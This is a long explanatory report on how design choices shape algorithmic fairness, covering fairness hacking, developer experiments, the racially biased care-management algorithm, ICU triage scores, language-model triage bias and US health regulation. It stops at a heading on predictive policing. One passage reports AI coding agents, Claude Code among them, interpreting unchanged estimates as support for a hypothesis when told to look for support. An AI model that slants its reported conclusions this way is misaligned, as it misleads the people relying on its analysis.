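The extreme scores need some caution because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, or one person in 10,000. If a test set contained only three insured people from that group, one changed prediction would move the group's true positive rate by 33 percentage points, which could be enough to set the score for the whole model. Some of the spread and apparent importance of the split may therefore come from a handful of people. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and got very similar results, which rules out a fluke of one particular split but doesn't solve the problem of tiny groups.

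Merging the small groups would give steadier numbers, but it can hide real differences. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of insured white people, 60% of insured Black people and 100% of insured Asian people. The largest gap between groups is 40 percentage points. If the insured Black and Asian groups are the same size and the developer merges them, the model correctly identifies 80% of the merged group and the gap disappears.

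Simson and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by evaluating every finished model in 28 ways. They merged the minority groups or kept them separate, included or excluded the groups missing from the training data, and used seven test populations, such as US citizens only or residents of Los Angeles only. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under the most favorable one. Simson and colleagues call choosing an evaluation for its result *fairness hacking*. A regulator can therefore learn little from a single good score unless the company also explains how it chose the test.

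These results come from one dataset, and Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same decisions will matter most elsewhere. They also included some options they strongly discourage, such as dropping minority groups, and weighted every combination equally, although real teams would favour some over others. The analysis shows how much discretion developers have, but not how they use it, because no developers took part.

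### Four hundred engineers and one task

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a randomised experiment with about 400 engineers. Roughly four-fifths were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers with nearly four years of experience on average. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with real test scores. To check directly for discrimination, the researchers also had the programs assess pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

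Chance determined which of four groups an engineer joined:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Biased | None |
| Unbiased | None |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The reminder, plus a plain-language paper on correcting for biased samples |

"Biased" here means that the people in the training data did not represent the population. Employers often face this problem because they have performance records only for people they hired. If a firm hired only women with exceptional grades, it would have no records of how other women perform.

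Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But better data also led the engineers to work longer hours and respond more strongly to rewards for good performance, which accounted for a third of the benefit. Part of the data's effect therefore depended on the people using them, a modest example of the interaction between social and technical factors that the sociotechnical claim describes.

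The researchers also compared engineers by gender, ethnicity and score on an implicit association test about gender and careers. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased code. The evidence is weak for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample. That is around 20 people, or five in each arm of the experiment, so it could easily have missed a real difference among them. The result for gender is more informative because about 29% of the engineers were women.

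A mixed team did have one advantage. Engineers from the same demographic group, and men in particular, tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. The reason is statistical. If two programs have errors with the same variance, σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

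Averaging two programs' predictions removes 20% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and half if the errors are uncorrelated. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that both programs share. If both underestimate women's scores by five points, so does the average. A mixed team can therefore be more accurate than a uniform one but just as biased.

The reminder also made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the variance of their errors rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A company that relied on training would need to check that its engineers could apply what they had read.

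These results count against a simple version of the claim about developers, that prejudiced people write prejudiced code and hiring different people fixes it. They also give some support to the critic who thinks social causes act mainly through the data.

The results provide much less evidence about developers' values, because the experiment removed most of the choices that values could affect. Every engineer predicted the same quantity, and each prediction had a right answer. Nobody had to set a threshold or decide whether an employer should rank applicants by their predicted maths ability. A team with other priorities might have chosen a different target or turned the job down.

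Bias in the data can also result from someone's decision about money, which makes the contrast between biased data and biased programmers less sharp than it sounds. The researchers decided who received a representative sample in the experiment, but in a company a manager decides whether to pay for one.

### Choices made before the coding starts

A more recent experiment covers an earlier stage, when a team decides what its software should do. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to plan an AI system for approving loans. Each pair read 24 short descriptions of possible features and rated their priority from one to four. The researchers had classed the features as fair, unfair or neutral without telling the students.

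Thirteen of the pairs included at least one student who identified as LGBTQIA+. Both groups generally favoured the fair features, but the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ student rejected unfair ones more consistently. They also gave more reasons related to inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs focused on practical goals.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers paired the students at random, before anyone had disclosed their identity. But they collected several kinds of demographic information afterwards and focused on sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. With only 27 pairs, a few unusual ones could account for the difference. Since nobody built the system, the experiment does not show that any loan applicant would have fared differently.

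Professionals describe similar benefits. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people from four AI teams at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. Interviewees credited diverse teams with noticing biases and questioning assumptions. Because these are people's accounts of their own workplace, they cannot show whether a less diverse team would have released a worse model.

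Demographic background is at best an indirect measure of what someone values. Social scientists have looked at opinions more directly, in an experiment where 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later re-analysis found that researchers' prior views were associated with the methods they chose and the conclusions they reported.

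In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) say, by contrast, that prior beliefs were not strongly associated with results, either in the immigration experiment or in one where 29 teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Researchers tend to have strong opinions about immigration, so if the link is hard to detect there, it may be weaker still in a routine software project. But these teams had to answer a fixed question, so their results leave out the same early choices as the maths experiment.

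### Employers, deadlines and money

Workplace studies suggest that commercial and practical pressures often determine those early choices. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project concerned people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. The business wanted to supply car dealers with better leads, but had no direct measure of lead quality. The team considered several definitions of a good lead and moved towards one based on credit scores. Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated such definitions during the work, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind.

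In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fair AI. One had helped to develop a credit-scoring model for a bank. The project could in principle have produced several models, such as one predicting default within six months and another within a year, but the bank's budget did not cover building and maintaining them all. The choice of period matters to borrowers, because the six-month model would rate someone who is likely to default after nine months as safe, while the one-year model would rate them as risky.

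Business aims can also affect what a lender means by fairness. Suppose a lender uses a model that approves 500 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, and loses 5% of the money it lends to each group. The lender could call the model fair because the loss ratios are equal, or because the model never uses the applicant's sex, even though men are five times as likely to get a loan.

Fahimi and colleagues use *tinkering*, a term from the sociology of science, to describe how researchers adapt their methods to whatever is available. One interviewee wanted to test an algorithm on its intended users but tested it on colleagues instead, to save the work of recruiting people. Another sent PhD students to do "short ethnographic studies" at partner organisations. These lasted several days, far less than ethnography usually takes, and the students had no formal training in the method. Projects typically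 ran for three to five years, and researchers often left out studies of real users when time was short.

Several of these scientists wanted to do more of this work, so a lack of concern does not explain the shortcuts. One thought diverse teams were obviously important but also had to keep existing staff employed. A professor in Belgium, however, argued that the field should concentrate on correcting the distorted picture in the data and leave political questions to others. The study had only ten interviewees, most from one EU-funded project, so it can show how these pressures work but not how common they are.

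Developers who do raise concerns may have little effect. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people between 2021 and 2023, including AI researchers, developers and activists. Many saw ethics paperwork as a chore. One engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release forms for one product and then had to do them for every later product. Another engineer disliked *model cards*, standard documents that describe a model's uses and limits, because two people might fill them in differently. His team was trying to automate them.

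In one case, a woman of colour was working on a virtual reality product that showed users a pair of white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours, first citing research on the commercial benefits and then describing her own experience of using the device. Her colleagues told her nobody had asked for it, and the team made the hands grey. Her background had helped her notice the problem, but she did not have the power to fix it. Cowgill and colleagues could not have detected a team overruling one of its members, because each of their engineers wrote a program alone.

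*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) also suggests that employers matter. One practitioner said that evaluating a system becomes difficult if the company has no policies on bias and does not test for fairness. If that is right, a well-meaning engineer at such a company may never find out that a model is unfair.

Developers may also take a project's purpose for granted. *Auditing Practitioner Judgment for Algorithmic Fairness Implications* (Obi and Gray, 2023) describes two one-hour sessions with a total of five graduate students, who planned an AI-generated imitation of a celebrity and a system to track how long people spoke in meetings and how often others interrupted them. While planning the imitation, the students asked whether it was acceptable to use people's faces without permission, but none questioned the ethics of the goal. Students in a research session have little reason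 to refuse the task, so this is weak evidence about professionals. It does fit the pattern in the fieldwork, where people discuss methods more readily than aims.

Published research gives developers little encouragement to consider the social effects of their work. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. The papers mostly emphasised qualities such as performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% explained how the project related to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. Some of this is convention, and researchers working on a general method may have no particular use in mind. But a developer who follows the example of these papers will learn to justify a design by its performance.

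### When AI agents make the choices

Developers now leave many design decisions to AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. In an experiment, a researcher can change an agent's outlook and keep everything else the same, which would be hard to do with people.

Bertran and colleagues had AI agents test hypotheses in about 5,000 runs, using four language models and three datasets. The agents' instructions ranged from scepticism about a hypothesis to open encouragement to search for a supporting result. With the same data and hypothesis, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than under scepticism. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

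Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and ran each 20 times. When they prompted the agents with anti-immigration views, the agents changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. When they directly told Claude Code to look for supporting results, the share of its runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, so the bias was in how it interpreted them.

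In both experiments, an explicit instruction had more effect than a suggested opinion. If agents that build scoring systems behave the same way, whoever writes their instructions will have a great deal of influence. But neither experiment measured fairness.

Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, studied a choice more closely connected to fairness, which attributes a program uses to predict outcomes such as reoffending and creditworthiness. They asked ten language models, mostly open models well behind the strongest ones, to write such programs from prompts that listed the available attributes. The models included sensitive attributes such as race and sex about 88% of the time. They were selecting attributes rather than including all of them. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, used 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as a person's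 favourite colour.

Bui and colleagues treat a model's use of protected attributes as a violation of a basic principle of fairness. That principle is a poor guide to how fair the outcomes are. In the health insurance example, whether race or sex was left out explained very little of the variation in fairness. It is more worrying that every program in a sample the researchers checked by hand used protected attributes as ordinary predictors, and none used them to measure or correct unfairness.

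Asking for fairness may not be enough either. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) had two AI agents build models to detect skin cancer from photographs. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, and unfairness by the gap in AUC between skin tones. Their requests to the agents ranged from one that did not mention fairness to one that suggested specific techniques.

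When the request was only "Be fair towards skin tone", one of the agents, AIDE, wrote programs that never used the skin-tone data. When given the most detailed request, it tried to correct for skin tone in all seven of its programs, often by giving extra weight to images of rarer skin tones, but the models were no fairer. For the darkest skin, they often ranked cases little better than chance, and reweighting could not fix that. A model that experts had built from a cleaned version of the same images was much fairer. Like the engineers who misapplied the technical paper, AIDE tried a known correction but failed to make it work. Both agents ran on OpenAI models from spring 2025, so current agents may well do better.

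In *FairAgent*, Dai and Zhang (2025) designed an agent that examines a dataset for bias, prepares the data and chooses a correction to suit the user's requirements, though the user still has to specify what fairness requires. They report significant gains in performance and shorter development times.

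## Healthcare triage: how the choice of prediction target decides who gets care

The experiments on developers stop before a model reaches the people it scores. To follow a design choice through to its effects, researchers need a system in real use, and companies rarely open theirs to outsiders. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, were able to study a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They had access to its inputs, scores and the patients' later health records, and traced a large racial gap to one decision, the choice of prediction target.

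This algorithm selects people for *care management*, whereas triage usually means sorting patients by urgency when staff or equipment can't treat everyone at once. Care management lasts for months and gives patients with complex needs attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Such programmes are expensive, so health systems offer them to few patients and use software to find them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

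### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally, a health system would enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient fares in the programme and how they would have fared outside it. Nobody can observe both, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This is often plausible but not always true, since some very sick people have needs that a nurse and extra appointments cannot meet.

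Need is hard to measure too, so the developers used cost as a proxy. Insurance claims already record cost, it combines every illness into one number, and sicker people cost more on average. Saving money is also one of the programme's aims. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, and it was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

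The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but exclude race. The hospital in the audit automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

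### Why equal illness produces unequal cost

Suppose two patients each have five equally severe chronic illnesses. The first lives near a clinic, can take paid time off for appointments, and receives $10,000 of care a year. The second has the same insurance but works shifts and has no car, so misses some appointments and receives $7,000 of care. A programme with a cut-off of $8,000 in predicted costs would admit only the first patient, even if the model predicted both patients' costs perfectly.

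The cut-off requires some patients to be sicker than others. The first patient costs $2,000 per illness and the second $1,400. If cost rises in proportion to illness, people like the first reach a cut-off of $8,000 with 4 illnesses, while people like the second need about 5.7. Lowering the cut-off lets in more people of both kinds, but the second kind always need 43% more illnesses to qualify. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the difference in cost is real.

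The gap in the hospital's data was smaller than in this example but still large. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if many of them were getting care late.

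Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two broad explanations in earlier research. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination, distrust of the health system or poor communication with doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

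### What the audit found

The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score *R* for calibration, that is, for equal average outcomes *Y* at equal scores:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The algorithm comes close to passing the test when the outcome *Y* is cost, but fails badly when *Y* is illness.

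| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe disease. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a standard measure of blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to estimate that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in the risk of death from any cause, and the blood sugar gap to a 30% difference.

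A check for statistical parity would have missed all this, because it compares selection rates and ignores how sick patients are. Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients, and by that measure it seems to favour them.

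Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places Black patients lost because of the gap. They took a white patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 such places, 288 would move from white patients to Black patients.

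The 46.5% figure measures the size of the gap, not how a better model would perform. The simulation ranks patients by their illnesses in the year the score is supposed to predict, and that information isn't available when the score is calculated. It also counts every chronic condition equally, although mild arthritis and heart failure create very different needs.

### Retraining on a different target

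To test the effect of the prediction target more fairly, Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, using the same method and again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They then examined the top 3% of each model's scores on the remaining third of the data.

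| Prediction target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. The racial make-up of the selected group varied much more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling between the first model and the last. A developer comparing these models on accuracy could easily have treated the choice as minor.

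The chronic-illness model fell far short of the simulated 46.5%, partly because prediction is imperfect. The model's target is also a proxy for health, since patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses as well as fewer bills. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to keep working together, without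 payment to the researchers, and to include improvements in a later version of the product.

This was a constructive response, and it makes the finding much harder to dismiss as a quirk of one hospital. The 84% figure comes from stored data and does not measure how many more Black patients any hospital enrolled. Enrollment also depends on the number of places and on doctors, who had corrected only a small part of the bias in the original hospital.

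### Whose values did the target express?

Predicting cost suited most of the organisations involved, but it served patients only to the extent that spending matched their needs. The developers got a clean, widely available measure that their industry already used. Insurers had an interest in predicting costs because they pay for care. The hospital treated these patients under risk-based contracts, which generally let a provider gain when its patients cost less than expected and lose when they cost more. The profit motive can't fully explain the choice of target, however, because non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

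Total cost was not a very good target even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents sudden deterioration that leads to hospital stays, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. An insurer interested only in saving money should therefore want to predict avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs identified more of them than the model trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%), and it also raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

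Just over half of the difference between the first and last models came from a target that served the insurer's own aim poorly. Closing that part requires closer attention to how the programme works, but no sacrifice of commercial values. The rest involves a real conflict, because moving from avoidable cost to chronic illness raises the Black share of the selected group to 26.7% but lowers the group's share of avoidable costs from 21.5% to 18.2%. Someone has to decide whether the programme exists mainly to prevent expensive hospital stays or to help the sickest people. The manufacturer's combined target is a compromise between cost and health, and the weight on each is a value judgement.

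The case gives some support to the critic who thinks that social causes act through data and code, which engineers can fix. Unequal access, distrust and discrimination all affected the model through one column of data. Replacing that column removed most of the measured gap without any reform of the clinics.

But engineers who examined only the model would have had little reason to replace it. It excluded race, predicted cost about equally reliably for both groups, and selected Black patients at a higher rate. They would have found the problem only by comparing the score with the programme's purpose. The size of the problem also depends on the setting, because the same code would give similar scores to people with the same illnesses in a region where they received the same care. We would expect this dependence on the sociotechnical view, although the audit covered only one health system and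 could not compare regions directly.

### Rationing intensive care

Triage proper raises the same problem with much higher stakes. In 2020, American states and hospitals prepared for possible shortages of ventilators and intensive care beds because of COVID-19. Many of their plans, called *crisis standards of care*, ranked patients with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. This score gives zero to four points each for the lungs, liver, kidneys, brain, circulation and blood clotting. Doctors devised it in the 1990s to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. The pandemic plans used it as a proxy for the chance of dying in hospital, and gave lower priority to patients with high scores.

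A high score therefore counts against the patient under a rationing plan, whereas in care management it counts in the patient's favor. Black patients lost places in care management because the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Rationing makes them less likely to get care if the score overestimates their risk of death.

The kidney points are one way this could happen. SOFA measures kidney function by the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Someone with stable, long-standing kidney disease and a creatinine level of 2.5 mg/dl gets two points before catching any infection. Suppose that person and a neighbour with healthy kidneys both catch pneumonia, and each gets five points for other organs. Many plans put patients with fewer than six points in the top priority group. The neighbour, with five points, is in that group, but the person with kidney disease, with seven,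 is not. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans. In the care-management audit, 7% of Black patients had active renal failure, compared with 3% of white patients.

The extra points would be justified if they reflected a higher risk of death. Ashana and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, using the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black. SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients and underestimated it for white patients. The priority groups from a widely used plan would have wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top group. Removing creatinine from the score reduced the racial error.

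Gershengorn and colleagues (2021) reached a more reassuring result in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation Algorithm*. They applied a rationing plan to patients at two American hospitals during the pandemic and found no association between race or ethnicity and priority. The two results are compatible because groups can receive similar priority on average even if the score overestimates one group's risk, just as the care-management algorithm could predict costs accurately while missing illness. Both studies simulated rationing, and the hospitals did not use these rankings to withhold treatment from the patients in the data.

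Even a perfectly accurate score would not determine what a triage plan should maximise. Suppose one ventilator is available. One patient has a 60% chance of surviving with it and would then live about 10 more years. Another has a 50% chance and would live about 20 more. Maximising the number of lives saved would mean treating the first patient, but maximising years of life would mean treating the second, whose expected gain is 10 years rather than 6.

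Counting years of life disadvantages people with chronic illnesses and groups in which those illnesses are more common. It can therefore turn past differences in health and access to care into lower priority for a ventilator. Supporters can reply that ignoring life expectancy wastes years that someone could have lived, and better mortality data will not settle that disagreement.

### Language models and the patient's described identity

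More recently, researchers have tested language models, which a doctor could ask how urgent a case is and what to do next. These models have no prediction target for triage that a hospital could inspect or replace. Their recommendations depend on patterns in the many kinds of text developers trained them on, and on later training. Researchers therefore usually test them by changing one detail of a case and comparing the answers.

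Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a very large test of this kind, described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They took 1,000 emergency department cases and wrote each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's described social identity. They gave the cases to nine language models, some proprietary and some open source, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, about six for each combination of case, version and model.

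The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the description labelled the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns.

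Comparing 31 versions with a reference version across nine models gives 279 comparisons for each kind of recommendation, and about 14 of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if identity made no difference. Omar and colleagues corrected for this, and the patterns remained.

Researchers auditing real patients' records have to decide which differences to adjust for, because Black and white patients differ in many ways besides race. This design avoids that problem by using cases that are identical apart from the label, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the label.

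Not every difference in recommended care is unfair. A doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who could have recovered at home if they had housing. Clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences Omar and colleagues found, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, but someone still has to judge whether each difference is justified, for each identity and recommendation. It is also unclear in some of these comparisons which group is worse off. An extra nurse is nearly always welcome, but an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can insult the patient and delay treatment for the real complaint.

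Other tests suggest that the pattern varies with the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) describes a test of three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status often affected the models' answers, and education affected them less often. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when it wrote teaching cases for medical students.

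Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, compared language models with conventional machine learning for emergency triage. The language models handled missing data better, which is an advantage in emergency departments, where records are often incomplete. They also performed better on patients unlike those in the training data. However, the researchers also examined combinations of sex and race and found bias.

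These experiments measure advice on written cases, without a doctor to accept or reject it or a patient to treat. The models Omar and colleagues tested are also well behind current ones, so the effects may differ in size in newer models. A hospital that wants to use a newer model could rerun the test on its own cases at modest cost.

### What US law requires

The main American rule on these tools comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current regulation in 2024. Its section on "patient care decision support tools" has three parts, which appear in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online edition of the rules:

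- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools.
- They have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use input variables measuring any of those attributes.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

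The first part took effect in July 2024, and organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two.

The definition covers any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Two law firm summaries give examples. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* includes formulas, calculators and risk-assessment tools among its examples, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* adds paper flowcharts for triage. On this reading, a SOFA-based rationing plan and a language model that advises emergency doctors would both count. But the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that many healthcare tools fall outside the definition because they don't support clinical decisions.

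A hospital's duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. It clearly covers a formula that adjusts a patient's kidney function for race. The care-management algorithm excluded race, so the duty would cover it only because it used age and sex. A version without those two inputs could be just as unfair to Black patients, but the hospital would have no specific duty to identify it. The general ban would still apply, but somebody would first have to discover the problem. Hospitals would be more likely to find it if the rule also required them to check what each tool predicts.

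In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it could no longer enforce them. It said it would continue to enforce the rest, including the protections for race, age and disability. The ruling matters for language models because gender identity could change the advice they give.

In July 2026 HHS also ended *disparate-impact liability* under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if unintentionally. HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to aim for racial balance. It will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact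 Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the change leaves them with effectively no way to challenge it under that law.

The July rule left the text on decision tools unchanged, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination and its enforcement methods from Title VI. It is therefore uncertain whether HHS would act against a hospital that used a cost-based algorithm without intending to disadvantage anyone. The 2019 audit found this kind of unintended harm, a large racial gap that resulted from a reasonable business decision.

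Hospitals may also find it harder to learn how their tools work. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these included who paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how its developers had validated it and what its known risks were. HHS abolished the requirement in a rule finalized in October 2026. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that officials expect the whole rule, which also removes 14 other certification criteria, to cut compliance costs by $1.55 billion. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some changes following on 1 January 2027. Hospitals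 will still have to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their tools, but they may have to rely on their vendor contracts to find out what those tools predict.

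## Predictive policing: how patrols and neighbourhoods shape the data

Some police forces use software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Police records are a proxy for crime, like the cost data behind the care-management algorithm, because police know about only some crimes. Officers also create some of the records themselves, so a forecast that sends them to a neighbourhood can change the data behind later forecasts.

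### Predicting places and predicting people

A *place-based* system forecasts where crimes will happen, usually as a list of small areas for officers to patrol on their next shift. A *person-based* system forecasts who will commit a crime or become a victim of one. Kristian Lum and William Isaac open *To predict and serve?* (2016) with a person-based example. In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record, but he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list".

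The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology, recounts what newspapers later found about such lists. In Chicago, 85% of the people with the highest risk scores were Black men. In Pasco County, Florida, sheriff's deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people their system had picked out. At least one in ten people on that list was a minor.

Unlike a person-based list, which singles out individuals, a place-based forecast can affect everyone who lives in an area or passes through it. Most of them will never know the forecast exists.

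### How a place-based system works

The best-studied place-based system is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. The company that sold it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. A police department gives the software the type, place and time of each recorded incident. The software divides the city into squares of 500 by 500 feet, forecasts the number of incidents in each, and marks the squares with the highest forecasts. Officers patrol the marked squares when they have time. The department then adds any new incidents to its records, and the software makes another forecast.

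PredPol's founders adapted a model of earthquakes, in which each shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Crime can follow a similar pattern, since burglars often return to the same area and gang violence can provoke retaliation. The model estimates the rate of incidents in square *r* at time *t* as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum covers every earlier incident there, at times *t<sub>i</sub>*. Each incident triggers θ further incidents on average, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. An incident today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the forecast. A week later, it adds only about 0.01.

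The formula uses no information about residents, and the company has argued that leaving out race protects civil rights. As with the care-management algorithm, the records can still carry information about race.

### The feedback loop

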